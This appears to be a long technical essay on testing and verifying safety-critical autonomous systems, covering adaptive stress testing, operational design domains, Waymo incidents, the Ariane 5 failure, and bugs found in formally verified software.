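Falsification is an automated search in simulation for behavior that violates a specification. It scores each run by how close the run came to a violation. *ScenicRules* (Chang, Beyazit and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual rules for calculating this score. For "the distance is at least 2 meters", the score is the distance in meters minus 2. The score for "A and B" is the lower of the two scores. The score for "always A" is A's lowest score at any moment of the run, and the score for "eventually A" is its highest. A negative score means that the run violated the requirement.

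In the braking example, the gap must always stay above zero, so each run's score is its smallest gap. Both cars again travel at 25 m/s, 30 meters apart, and the following car brakes at 8 m/s² after half a second. If the program makes the lead car brake at 8, 10 and 12 m/s², the scores are 17.5, 9.7 and 4.5 meters. The falling scores lead the program to try 15 m/s², which gives −0.7 meters, a collision. With only pass/fail results, the first three runs would have given the program no direction, because all three passed.

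If the engineer had limited the lead car's braking to 8 m/s², the program would never have found this collision. But no ordinary car brakes at 15 m/s², so a failure found this way may never happen on a real road.

### Looking for the most likely failure

Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) point out in *Adaptive Stress Testing* that a simulated environment can almost always cause a failure, for example by making an oncoming car swerve across the road at the last moment. They therefore look for the most likely failure.

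Their simulation runs in steps. At each step t, the program chooses a disturbance xₜ, such as a gust of wind or a pedestrian's change of speed. The environment model gives the probability p(xₜ | sₜ) of that disturbance when the simulation is in state sₜ. The goal is to

maximize p(x₀ | s₀) × p(x₁ | s₁) × … × p(xₜ₋₁ | sₜ₋₁), where the run ends in a failure at step t.

This is a sequential decision problem, so the program can use reinforcement learning, which improves choices by trial and error. Its reward at each step is the logarithm of the disturbance's probability, so less likely disturbances earn a lower reward. At the end of the run, it receives a fixed bonus if a failure occurred, or a penalty equal to the run's distance from a failure. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so if the bonus is large enough relative to the penalty, the run with the highest total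 reward is the most likely failure.

Suppose the following car's radar reports every quarter of a second and loses one report in ten. Each report lost just after the lead car starts to brake delays the following car's brakes by a quarter of a second, or 6.25 meters of travel. At any step, the lead driver brakes fully with a probability of 1 in 1,000, and the lead car hits something and stops instantly with a probability of 1 in 10 million. The bonus for a collision is zero. The table leaves out ordinary events, whose probabilities are close to 1.

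| Disturbances | Probability | Sum of logarithms | Smallest gap | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | about 1 | 0 | 30 m | −30 |
| Lead driver brakes fully | 10⁻³ | −6.9 | 17.5 m | −24.4 |
| The same, with one lost report | 10⁻⁴ | −9.2 | 11.25 m | −20.5 |
| The same, with two lost reports | 10⁻⁵ | −11.5 | 5 m | −16.5 |
| The same, with three lost reports | 10⁻⁶ | −13.8 | Collision | −13.8 |
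| Lead car stops on the spot | 10⁻⁷ | −16.1 | Collision | −16.1 |

The reward rises with each lost report, which guides the program toward the collision that occurs when three are lost. The engineer entered the loss rate and the braking rate separately and may never have noticed that three lost reports use up the whole margin. Under the earlier classification of accidents, this is an unforeseen consequence.

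The method can also test software whose workings are hidden, because the program only has to control the simulator's random numbers. Researchers still use it, for example on ships in *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026).

### Aircraft that nearly collide

Lee and colleagues applied the method to prototypes of ACAS X, the aircraft collision avoidance system that others have partly verified with formal proofs. They simulated 100 encounters between two aircraft, starting from realistic positions likely to lead to trouble. The program controlled how the pilots flew when they had no instruction to follow. In 18 encounters, it caused a near-collision, in which the aircraft came closer than ACAS X is designed to allow. Random sampling with the same computing time found none.

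The 18 percent comes from a program that searched for ways to cause collisions, so it is not an accident rate. In almost 6 million simulated encounters without such a search, a later prototype allowed about 1.7 near-collisions per 10,000 encounters.

In several cases, two aircraft swapped altitudes during the five seconds a pilot took to respond. An instruction to climb then sent the lower aircraft up toward the other one. In other cases, a pilot turned unusually hard, accelerated suddenly toward the other aircraft, or at first did the opposite of what the system had instructed. Lee and colleagues rarely found a single cause. They do not count how many cases were the pilots' fault, but all the kinds they describe depend on how the pilots happened to be maneuvering.

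With three aircraft, the program found near-collisions in 25 of 100 encounters. Some occurred because ACAS X coordinates aircraft in pairs, with one climbing and the other descending. An aircraft that receives conflicting messages from two others normally stays level while they fly above or below it. In rare encounters, all three aircraft received conflicting messages, and the system gave them the same vertical speed. They then flew toward each other without separating.

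This is strong evidence that a search can find emergent hazards, because testing the aircraft in pairs would not reveal the problem. The problem has the same structure as that of the battery that can power either the camera or the brake pump but not both. However, the developers of ACAS X already knew about the problem, and the researchers had chosen to simulate three aircraft.

A comparison of ACAS X with the older system, TCAS, exposed an interaction between software and pilots. In one encounter, TCAS told the pilots to change altitude just as the aircraft were crossing. By the time they responded, the instructions were bringing the aircraft closer together. TCAS reversed the instructions, again too late, and the aircraft crossed in altitude three times before nearly colliding. ACAS X avoided this by giving its instructions slightly earlier.

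The simulated pilots always obeyed after a fixed delay, and the simulator included no air traffic controller, so the search could not have found the sequence of events at Überlingen. The simulator also left out the early warnings that make pilots aware of nearby traffic, which is partly why Lee and colleagues think sudden maneuvers toward another aircraft are even rarer in reality than in their model.

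### A pedestrian who walks into a car

*Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koren, Alsaif and colleagues, 2019) tested a simulated car approaching a crosswalk at 25 mph. The car was designed to stop for the nearest pedestrian in the road but ignored anyone still on the sidewalk. The search controlled the pedestrians' movements and the errors in the car's measurements of them.

The search found a collision in each of three scenarios. In the first, a pedestrian turned toward the car and walked into it. In the third, one of two pedestrians did much the same. Koren and colleagues blame the pedestrian in both cases. In the second scenario, the pedestrian started 2 meters further from the road and walked almost straight across. They blame the car, which reacted only once the pedestrian was in the road, and suggest extending its sensing beyond the curb.

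A search based on a neural network needed about a million simulation steps for the scenario with two pedestrians, compared with 1.6 billion for the tree search that Lee and colleagues used. In the second scenario, where a collision was easy to find, it needed a little under half as many steps as the tree search.

Koren and colleagues conclude that the search should count only collisions for which the car is responsible, which requires a formal model of blame. This restriction would remove cases that don't help a designer, such as a pedestrian who walks into a car. But it could hide hazards, since a car can be dangerous even when rules such as Responsibility-Sensitive Safety don't assign it blame.

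Ranking failures by likelihood avoids the question of blame, but the ranking depends on the pedestrian model. In Koren and colleagues' simulation, the pedestrians kept walking in the same direction on average and did not react to the car. Real pedestrians may jump back, or step out because they expect the car to stop. Koren and colleagues leave a more realistic model to future work.

### From the simulator to a test track

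In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) checked whether simulated failures also happen with a real car. They built a detailed digital copy of a test track in California and wrote a Scenic program in which an automated car turns right as a pedestrian starts to cross, hesitates, and then walks on. The program varied when the pedestrian started, how far they walked before hesitating, and how long they hesitated. The car's center had to stay more than 2.5 meters from the pedestrian.

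About 2 percent of 1,294 simulated tests broke this requirement. The researchers chose two failing tests, three that passed but lay close to failures, and two that passed comfortably. They then ran these seven tests 23 times on the track with a real car and a pedestrian dummy.

| Result in simulation | Track runs | Unsafe track runs |
|---|---|---|
| Failed | 8 | 5 (62.5 percent) |
| Passed, close to failures | 10 | 1 |
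| Passed comfortably | 5 | 0 |

In one of the five unsafe runs of the failing tests, the car hit the dummy after losing sight of it for at least a second. In four of the six unsafe runs overall, the car kept switching between giving way and trying to pass first. A test with a pedestrian who simply walks across might not have revealed this problem. Setting up the track tests took eight people half a day, so choosing promising tests in simulation saved a lot of work.

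The passing tests are weaker evidence. On the track, 14 of their 15 runs were safe, but passing tests made up 98 percent of the simulated tests. If only 1.3 percent of them were unsafe on the track, they would produce as many unsafe runs as all the failing tests. Five safe runs of the comfortable cases are too few to rule out a rate that low.

Fremont and colleagues also compared four track runs with new simulations of the same events. On a measure that combines errors in position and timing, the paths differed at worst by about 5 to 11 meters or seconds. They conclude that the simulator was not accurate enough to give guarantees about the real car.

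Simulators have improved since then, but *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), an interview study at several companies, reports that newer techniques still cannot remove the gap between simulation and reality. *Generalizable Robustness Testing of DNN-Based Robotic Navigation Systems via XAI-Guided Search* (2026) tested disturbances in simulation and on a physical robot. The simulation missed 28 of the disturbances that made the physical robot fail and revealed the rest, about 67 percent.

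### Combinations of known rules

*ScenicRules*, a 2026 benchmark, has 19 rules for a car, from avoiding collisions to driving smoothly. It includes 200 common traffic situations and 27 based on reports of real collisions involving automated vehicles. Chang and colleagues used it to search for failures in two fairly simple driving programs.

Between 77 and 99 percent of runs broke at least one rule, depending on the driving program and the type of situation. A run counts as a failure even if the car breaks only a minor rule, so these are not crash rates. The variety of failures is more informative. In 3,000 runs of common situations with a pedestrian, one driving program broke 350 different combinations of rules. In two runs of another scenario, an oncoming car turned left across the test car's path. The test car hit it in one run and swerved off the road to avoid it in the other.

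The search found combinations that nobody had listed, but they all consisted of violations of existing rules. In a scene with no vehicle behind the test car, sudden braking for no reason can look like a passenger comfort problem.

*STCLocker* (2025) searches for deadlocks, situations in which several automated vehicles each wait for the others and none moves. People confirmed an average of 46.4 deadlocks with one driving system and 48.2 with another whose vehicles could communicate. A deadlock requires more than one vehicle, so it is emergent in the strict sense. But the researchers first had to decide that deadlocks mattered and write a program to recognize them. A search that checked only for collisions would have classified the stationary cars as safe.

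### Simulators that learn from recordings

Simulators that learn from recordings could reduce this dependence on what engineers think of, because nobody has to program each object and behavior. In *AutoWorld*, Pourkeshavarz, Liu and Rhinehart (2026) trained a traffic simulator partly on raw laser-scanner data, which contains details missing from the usual simplified outlines of vehicles and roads. This reduced collision rates in the generated traffic by 36 percent. Most collisions between simulated cars are probably errors, so having fewer of them makes ordinary traffic more realistic, but not necessarily the rare real crashes.

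Waymo (2026) makes a stronger claim for the Waymo World Model, which generates camera and laser-scanner data for its driverless cars. The model builds on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind system trained on a very large and varied set of videos. Waymo writes that this training lets it explore situations its fleet never observed directly, such as a tornado, an elephant and a flooded street with floating furniture.

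A simulator trained on video is an advance on one that contains only what engineers put in. With enough videos, the training data probably includes cars on ferries, for example, even if nobody thought to add them. The simulator might also produce combinations that no engineer would have requested.

However, some influences do not appear in the training data. Videos of streets do not record the supply voltage of a car's camera, so a model trained on them cannot learn that a brake pump can make the camera restart. Engineers could connect the model to a simulation of the car's electrical system, but they would have to think of doing so.

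Someone also has to choose what to simulate. Waymo's engineers control the model with text prompts, driving inputs and scene layouts. *M4World* (2026), which describes another learned driving simulator, explains that developers usually define rare cases one by one. Its researchers used a few video clips to adapt their simulator to produce a truck carrying a tree. A language model could propose such cases automatically, so that less depends on engineers' imagination.

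Simulating unusual scenes can also distract from familiar ones. In November 2026, nine months after announcing its model, Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that some had entered closed freeway lanes and failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. A simulator that can generate a tornado can presumably generate a closed lane, so a company that can simulate a situation may still not find and fix the problem in time.

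Learned simulators also don't automatically provide the probabilities that adaptive stress testing needs. A video collection may show tornadoes more or less often than drivers encounter them. Dangerous events are rare in driving data, and *Conditional Flow-VAE for Safety-Critical Traffic Scenario Generation* (2026) warns that repeating the few recorded examples too often in training leads to overfitting, where a model fits those examples too closely to generalize.

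A learned simulator can also score well on average and still be badly wrong in some situations. Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Where World Models Break*, searched several learned models for such situations and found failures that recurred in repeated tests. A search for crashes may reach one of these situations and report a crash that could not happen, or miss a real one because the simulator predicts a safe outcome.

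### When the search finds nothing

The search by Lee and colleagues found no near-collision in 82 of the 100 encounters between two aircraft. They note that there might have been none to find, or that the search might have missed one. Repeating the search with more computing time can help, but usually cannot show which is true.

In experiments by Shi and colleagues, the result depended heavily on the search method. For one model, each search could try 64 of 12,016 possible starting situations. Random search found a prediction error above their threshold in 10.9 percent of attempts, and their best method found one in 54.7 percent. Such errors existed among the possible situations every time, so even the best method found none of them in nearly half of its attempts.

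We can use these rates to calculate how much a search that finds no failure should reassure an engineer. Suppose the engineer thinks a model has a 50 percent chance of containing a failure of this kind. After one search with the best method finds nothing, the chance falls to 0.453/(0.453 + 1), or 31 percent. If that search was random instead, the chance falls only to 47 percent.

The best method has no such advantage if the score doesn't change as the search gets closer to the failure. Suppose a software error disables the brakes under one combination of speed, distance and timing that makes up a millionth of all the possibilities. The smallest gap looks normal in every other run, so it can't guide the optimizer toward the error. Ten thousand runs have about a 1 percent chance of finding it.

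Engineers also cannot assume that a car which handles a difficult situation will handle easier ones. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) explains that this assumption is common in testing hardware and real-time systems but generally does not hold for automated driving.

A simulation search that finds one failure can still miss most of the risk. According to *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024), these searches tend to settle on a single failure, such as the most likely or most severe. If there are 1,000 other ways to fail, each a tenth as likely as the one found, together they carry 100 times as much risk.

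A search that finds no failures also doesn't establish a failure rate. If enough random runs produce no failure, engineers can rule out a given failure rate for the simulated system, as calculated earlier. They usually can't do this with the same number of runs chosen by an optimizer, because the optimizer doesn't pick situations with the same frequency as the environment model. Engineers can correct for this by weighting the runs, but only if they know how much more or less often the optimizer chose each situation than the environment model would have.

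## Whether a restricted operating domain makes the model adequate

Engineers who cannot model a whole city can restrict a car to certain roads, weather and hours, and then model only those conditions. A system's operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions in which it is designed to work. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) quotes the usual definition, from the engineering association SAE International. It covers limits on weather, place and time of day, as well as "the requisite presence or absence of certain traffic or roadway characteristics".

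### How engineers describe a domain

ISO 34503, *Road Vehicles* (2023), sorts operating conditions into fixed scenery such as roads and junctions, environmental conditions such as rain and light, and moving elements such as traffic. Engineers subdivide each group as finely as they need. If they include rain without further detail, they include every kind of rain, so a car that can handle only light rain needs an explicit limit, such as 2.5 mm an hour. Similarly, if they include a zone on the map, they include everything inside it that they do not exclude.

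This default puts the burden on the developer. If nobody remembers that the zone contains a railway crossing, the crossing still belongs to the domain and the car has to be safe there, even though nobody will have tested it at the crossing.

Conditions can depend on one another. In one of ISO's examples, a car may drive at up to 70 km/h when it is not raining and 40 km/h when it is. With the half-second delay and braking rates used so far, the car stops within 33 meters from 70 km/h on a dry road and 18 meters from 40 km/h on a damp one. But when the rain stops, the limit returns to 70 km/h while the road is still damp, and the car needs about 48 meters to stop. The limit should instead depend on the road surface, which ISO's classification also includes.

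### The domain as an assumption

The operational design domain (ODD) is part of the assumption A in the contract for the whole car. ISO distinguishes it from the "target operational domain", the real conditions where the car will drive, which corresponds to the environment E in contract algebra. The contract applies only if E ⊆ A, so the ODD must include everything that can happen in the target domain. ISO concedes that no practical ODD will be that exhaustive.

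If the contract means only "A implies G", a car outside its operating domain may do anything. ISO therefore calls for a fallback when the car leaves the domain, such as stopping safely, slowing down or handing over to a person. An engineer can write this fallback as a second contract.

| Situation | Assumption | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the domain | All conditions are within the ODD | The car drives safely |
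| Leaving the domain | Conditions were within the ODD until now and change no faster than a stated rate | The car notices in time and completes its fallback |

The second contract assumes less about the environment, but it still assumes that the car will have time to park once conditions start to worsen. There is usually time when it rains, because rain builds up over minutes, but not when a truck spills oil on the road just ahead of the car.

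### Where a narrow domain works

Railways are a favorable case. Wiesbrock models the operating domain of an obstacle detection system for automatic trains. The clearance gauge, the space around the track that must be free for a train to pass, matters most. The model represents a track as a list of segments, each with a length, a curvature and a direction, and locates each signal by its distance along the track.

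The braking car's contracts relied on assumptions about the lead driver and the lane ahead. On a railway, the signaling system normally lets only one train at a time into each section of track. Another component therefore guarantees the distance to the train ahead, and the railway can inspect and repair that component. The rails also rule out lane changes. Road users are still present where a road crosses the track, and Wiesbrock's model includes both the crossings and the vehicles on them. A fully fenced line would remove the road users too.

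A low speed limit can remove the need for some assumptions, even without a fence. A shuttle traveling at 20 km/h stops in just under 6 meters, even on a damp road. If it keeps that gap, it can avoid a collision even when the vehicle ahead stops instantly, so the engineer no longer needs an assumption about how hard that vehicle brakes. At 90 km/h, the same protection requires the 52-meter gap calculated earlier, even on a dry road. Limiting speed is probably the most reliable kind of restriction, but few people would accept 20 km/h for a trip across a city.

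Restricting the operating domain to motorways supports the model's adequacy less than it seems to, because people can still be on foot there. ISO describes motorways as roads where pedestrians and non-motorized vehicles are prohibited, but the road is still a motorway when a driver gets out of a broken-down car. The restriction therefore only replaces the assumption that nobody is on foot with the assumption that people obey the prohibition and never need to break it.

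### Conditions and behaviors

*Probabilistic Safety Verification for an Autonomous Ground Vehicle* (2025) describes each situation with yes-or-no variables. Ten variables give 1,024 situations, and thirty give more than a billion. Restricting the operating domain halves the number of situations for each variable it fixes.

We can do a similar count with ISO's categories. There are eight types of drivable area, four kinds of lane marking (clear, blurred, temporary or none) and three slopes (up, down or level). With four levels of rain and three of light, that makes 8 × 4 × 3 × 4 × 3 = 1,152 combinations. A car that drives only on motorways with clear markings, by day, in no more than light rain, faces 1 × 1 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 of them.

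Suppose there are six vehicles around the car, and each can hold its speed, accelerate, brake, move left, or move right. Together they have 5⁶ = 15,625 possible combinations of moves at each moment, and more than 9 × 10²⁰ possible sequences over five moments. The restriction that eliminated 99.5 percent of the conditions doesn't eliminate any of these sequences.

ISO deliberately leaves the behavior of other road users out of the operational design domain (ODD) and puts it in the test scenarios. In spring 2026 WMG, a research group at the University of Warwick, proposed correcting draft United Nations guidance on this point. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulation, WMG said the wording was factually wrong because an ODD does not define traffic behavior.

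Engineers don't have to check the sequences one at a time. The proof by Sharf and colleagues covered infinitely many motions of the lead car at once. A restricted domain also limits behavior indirectly, since a median barrier keeps most oncoming cars out of the lane. But the proof needed a limit on how hard the lead car brakes, which a description of the road does not include. Engineers therefore have to add assumptions about behavior to the domain, and choosing them is difficult.

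### How common each condition is

A list of permitted conditions also omits how often each one occurs. Suppose two cities lie entirely within the same domain, which permits both dry weather and rain, and a car fails on one trip in a million in dry weather and on ten in a million in rain. The car will fail on 1.45 trips per million in the city where it rains on 5 percent of trips, and on 4.6 per million in the city where it rains on 40 percent.

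For this reason, Wiesbrock proposes attaching a probability distribution to the domain. He illustrates the problem with software that recognizes 95 percent of cats and 85 percent of dogs. A tester who uses 900 pictures of cats and 100 of dogs measures an accuracy of 94 percent, while one with the opposite mix measures 86 percent. Germany has about four cats for every three dogs, so the correct figure there is 90.7 percent.

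Conditions on a railway combine in too many ways for anyone to write down a probability for each combination, so engineers state how common each condition is by itself and describe the main dependencies as functions, such as how temperature varies with the season. An algorithm completes the distribution and recomputes it when the engineers change a category. The engineers can then draw representative test cases from it and calculate how many they need. Wiesbrock reports that in earlier experiments even rough statistical models did significantly better than the usual method of covering combinations systematically.

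However, the separate frequencies don't determine how often conditions occur together. If it rains 10 percent of the time and is dark 40 percent of the time, it could be both rainy and dark from 0 to 10 percent of the time. If the train's camera misses obstacles mainly in dark rain, the estimated failure rate depends heavily on the dependency the engineer chose between rain and darkness. Wiesbrock proposes dividing the categories further until the system is about equally likely to fail throughout each one, but admits that engineers can hardly do this systematically in practice.

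### Leaving the domain without noticing

In April 2026 an empty Waymo car tried to drive through a flooded street in San Antonio, and the water swept it away. According to CultureMap San Antonio's *Waymo reboots San Antonio robotaxis after April flooding incident* (2026), the company suspended its service there. The company resumed service five months later with software that detects floodwater better and alerts that react faster to heavy rain.

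A car that has to detect the edge of its domain relies on perception to do so, but the perception contract guarantees accurate reports only inside the domain. In deep water or thick fog, perception could report an ordinary road without violating its contract, and nothing would then trigger a stop. Better flood detection would extend the domain, but the same problem would arise at the new edge.

Information from outside the car's own sensors can also be used to check whether conditions are within the domain. ISO allows a dispatcher to make this comparison. In November 2026, Waymo paused its service in the San Francisco Bay Area because of a storm forecast, as ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026) reports. A forecast can be wrong, but not for the same reasons that a camera fails in the rain.

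Regulators can also restrict a domain by map. On November 11, 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways after the cars had repeatedly driven into construction zones. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the company then stopped freeway rides in all its markets. A ban on construction zones alone would have disrupted much less service. But to obey it, the cars would have had to recognize the zones, which they had failed to do, or receive an accurate list of them.

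Stopping can also create hazards. The week before the Bay Area pause, Waymo cars stalled in heavy rain and caused disruptions, according to NewsTalk 1230's *Waymo Pauses San Francisco Service Due To King Tides* (2026). Suppose a city has 500 driverless cars in service, and each stops independently once in 1,000 hours. On average, one car stops every two hours, and a crew can collect it. A cloudburst that takes the whole city out of the domain could stop all 500 within minutes. Each car would fulfill its contract for leaving the domain, but together they could block ambulances. Pausing the service before the storm avoids this, so the forecast is useful for the fallback as well as for detection.

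### A request to restrict hours in Austin

After Waymo cars had repeatedly passed stopped school buses, Austin's school district (Austin ISD) demanded that the company stop driving from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. In its letter of November 20, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), the district said the pause should last until Waymo had made deeper software changes and could guarantee that its cars would obey the law.

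Restricting when a car operates suits the hazard of stopped school buses better than restricting where it operates. ISO lists school zones as fixed zones that a domain can include or exclude, but a school bus creates a temporary danger zone wherever it stops. Buses run at predictable hours, and a car can stay off the road during those hours without having to recognize a bus.

Four days later, in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, Topka (2025) of the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, asked Waymo whether it had complied or planned to. Waymo declined the district's request, and the district's police chief said the company "did not agree with our risk assessment" (WSMV, *Self-driving Waymo vehicles repeatedly passed stopped school buses, officials say*, 2025). According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, Waymo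 considered its recent software fixes sufficient and believed its cars now did better than human drivers around school buses. It also cited 12 times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians.

In contract terms, the district wanted Waymo to narrow the assumption, while Waymo wanted to keep the assumption and repair the guarantee. Waymo's crash record is relevant because a pause of just over eight hours a day would have moved some passengers into cars with human drivers, who may crash more often. But an average over all driving is weak evidence about one specific hazard to children. The district's condition for ending the pause was unrealistic if it required that no car ever break the law again.

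Later events support the district's view that the software fix was not enough. Education Week (2026) reports that violations continued after the update, that Austin repeated its request in January, and that Atlanta's schools had made a similar request. According to St-Pierre (2026), in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo*, Waymo says it has received no school bus citations since March 2026. Even if that means the problem is solved, the repair took about four months longer than the company had thought, and a pause would have prevented any violations during the restricted hours in the meantime.

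A smaller restriction might have satisfied both sides. School buses follow planned routes, so Waymo could have avoided only the streets where a bus was due in the next few minutes. This would have required the district to share its timetables, and preferably the buses' live positions, since buses run late.

### What the rules require

The United Nations adopted its first global regulation on automated driving systems on June 24, 2026. In *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles*, Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith (2026) expect Canada to update its standards in the coming years. A companion regulation, for countries that recognize each other's vehicle approvals, is still a draft. It was submitted in late July, and a notice followed. Countries have six months from that notice to object (United Nations, 2026), so the outcome will not be final until early 2027.

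Both regulations require monitoring of vehicles in service and rely less on fixed tests than on a safety case, which Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes as a structured, evidence-based argument that the vehicle is safe enough. Draft guidance lets assessors test a car inside its declared domain, at the boundary and outside it. But according to GlobalAutoRegs, the drafters left a common vocabulary for describing domains to future work, so manufacturers may describe similar domains in ways that are hard to compare. ISO 34503 also sets no requirements for monitoring the conditions it lists.

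SAE International proposed guidance that would treat a performance problem found in service as an unreasonable safety risk only if the risk arises within the declared domain. A narrow reading would repeat the weakness of "A implies G", because a manufacturer could say that a flooded street was outside the domain. But the car was still on a passable road when it failed to recognize the water ahead, so regulators should count that failure as within the domain.

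## Where verified and contract-specified software has failed

Engineers can also take a component outside its operating domain by installing it in a new system, as they did on the first Ariane 5 rocket, which carried a navigation unit designed for Ariane 4. Contracts should work better for software than for traffic, because programs have explicit inputs and outputs and a proof can cover every possible run. Software is therefore a demanding test of the claim that failures come from interactions nobody modeled.

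### The navigation unit on Ariane 5

On June 4, 1996, an Ariane 5 rocket veered off course about 37 seconds into its launch sequence and broke up. *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Ariane 5 Inquiry Board, 1996) traces the failure to software in the inertial reference unit, which measures the rocket's orientation and movements. The software was nearly the same as Ariane 4's.

Before launch, an alignment routine works out which way is down and which way is north. On Ariane 4 it kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off, so that the launch crew could restart an interrupted countdown without waiting 45 minutes or more for a new alignment. They used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 did not need the feature, but the engineers kept it, presumably because they were reluctant to change software that worked.

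The routine calculated a number called the horizontal bias, which depends on the rocket's horizontal velocity. It then converted this number to a 16-bit signed integer, which can be at most 32,767. Ariane 5 gained horizontal velocity five times as fast as Ariane 4, and about 30 seconds after lift-off the number exceeded that limit. The unit shut down, as its specification required after any software exception. The backup unit ran the same software and had shut down 0.05 seconds earlier. The main computer then read diagnostic data from the failed unit as flight data and swung the nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred.

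If the bias is proportional to horizontal velocity and the velocity grows steadily, the bias on Ariane 4 would have reached about 6,550 after 30 seconds and 8,700 after 40, roughly a quarter of the limit.

The engineers had identified seven variables that might cause such an error. They protected four and left three unprotected, including the horizontal bias, partly to keep the computer's workload below 80 percent. They believed these three were physically limited or had a large margin. The project partners also agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's requirements. The supplier therefore delivered a unit that behaved as specified. The rocket was still lost, much as systems theorists would expect.

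### Would a contract have helped?

Jézéquel and Meyer (1997), in *Design by Contract*, call this a "reuse specification error". They say the conversion routine should have carried a precondition, a statement in the code that the horizontal bias must not exceed a given maximum, and that this would probably have prevented the crash. Testers could have switched on automatic checks of the precondition. The checks could also have stayed on in flight, although Jézéquel and Meyer doubt that the computer had the capacity. Most importantly, they expect that reviewers would have compared every use of the routine with its precondition and noticed that Ariane 5 would violate it.

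In *Critique of "Put it in the contract"*, Garlington (1997), who had worked on flight control software for fighter aircraft, replied that each step could have failed. The team considered an overflow improbable, so they might not have written the precondition at all. They might also have written it wrongly, as Jézéquel and Meyer did. Their version applies to an integer, but the overflow occurred during the conversion from a floating-point number to an integer, before the check would have run. It also sets no lower limit. The supplier's reviewers might have overlooked even a correct precondition among many others, and they did not have the trajectory they needed to check it.

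Garlington's doubt about whether anyone would have written the precondition is the weakest of these objections, because the engineers had examined this conversion and would have known what to write if their method had required a precondition. The errors in the published version are easy to fix, but they are still significant because two experts made them when they already knew what had gone wrong.

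The objections about testing and flight are stronger. A precondition check would have helped in testing only if the tests had included Ariane 5's trajectory, and in those tests the overflow would have shut down the unit even without the check. In flight, a failed check would have raised an exception, and the unit shut down after any exception.

The review is the remaining safeguard to consider. The supplier knew how the unit calculated the horizontal bias, but its requirements did not include the trajectory. The company responsible for the whole rocket had the trajectory but little reason to read the unit's code. In an online exchange with Meyer, Gillon objected that the project had reused a complete hardware unit, not a software module (Meyer and Gillon, 2000).

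The contract therefore needed to be stated for the unit as a whole, for example, "this unit works only if horizontal velocity stays below a stated limit for the first 40 seconds". Engineers could have compared that directly with the planned trajectory. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board thought such a declaration of limits should be mandatory and would have exposed the mismatch. Jézéquel and Meyer were right that a missing contract mattered, but the people who could check a precondition would probably not have seen it inside the code. Jézéquel later said their article had been much less ambitious than Garlington took it to be.

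Garlington preferred an integrated test that feeds the real unit simulated flight signals. This test would have exposed the failure, since simulations after the accident reproduced it, and nobody would have had to suspect the horizontal bias beforehand. But in 1992 the project dropped its plan to include the real units in its system simulations, and a team that is confident in a component can skip a test as easily as it can omit a precondition.

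### Bugs around three verified systems

Nobody had formally verified the Ariane software. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three systems with machine-checked proofs. In each, several servers hold copies of the same data and must keep them consistent despite problems such as late messages.

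The researchers spent more than eight months looking for bugs. They read the code and looked for assumptions that might be false. They also ran the servers while a program reordered and duplicated network packets, interrupted disk writes and returned spurious errors. When they found a bug in one system, they checked the others for it. They found 16 bugs in all. (One passage mentions four bugs in the verification tools, but the full list has three.)

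| Where the bugs were | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | 2 | A check tests the wrong variable, so it always passes |
| Verification tools | 3 | After an interruption, the verifier reports that it found no errors |
| Interface with the network, disk and operating system | 11 | A server crashes when a request arrives in two pieces |
| Verified protocols | 0 | |

Chapar's proof assumed a reliable network, but its servers communicated over UDP, which can lose or duplicate packets. One duplicated packet could make a user see old data. The developers replied that the consistency guarantee holds if the network has the stated properties. That is correct under "A implies G", but the servers could still return wrong data. Comparing UDP's guarantees with the proof's assumption would have revealed the mismatch.

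In Verdi, a function generated from verified code ran out of memory when another server had fallen more than 500,000 requests behind. The proof did not cover memory use, just as the camera's contract did not cover its supply voltage.

IronFleet's verification tools had an emergent failure. The developers had packaged a 64-bit prover with 32-bit libraries, so the prover crashed. The program that managed the verification did not detect such crashes and reported success. Together, these faults made the tools accept any program, including one that asserted a falsehood.

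The researchers also disabled IronFleet's protection against executing a request twice by changing seven lines of code. The verifier still accepted the program, even though a customer's payment could then go through twice. The developers did not consider this a bug because they had never meant the specification to require that protection.

Fonseca and colleagues found no errors in the verified protocols, although they searched for them. A sample of one year's bug reports from four unverified systems included 12 protocol bugs, with at least one in each system. The researchers warn against comparing the totals, because the unverified systems are larger and have far more users. The three verified systems, all research prototypes, are also a small sample. Still, such protocols are notoriously hard to implement, so finding no protocol errors after eight months is good evidence that the proofs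 worked.

### Random programs and a verified compiler

A compiler translates a program into instructions for a processor. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) tested compilers with Csmith, a tool that writes random C programs. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the results and compared the outputs. In three years they reported more than 325 bugs, and every compiler they tested translated some programs incorrectly without reporting an error.

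CompCert is a compiler with a proof that much of its translation preserves a program's meaning. Six of its bugs produced wrong programs, all because of errors in the front end, which the proof did not cover at the time. Two more came from the formal description of the PowerPC processor, which omitted the limit on a 16-bit field. CompCert once put −44,432 in this field, whose minimum is −32,768. Ariane 5 exceeded the same kind of limit, but in CompCert's case the next program in the chain rejected the value, so no faulty program resulted.

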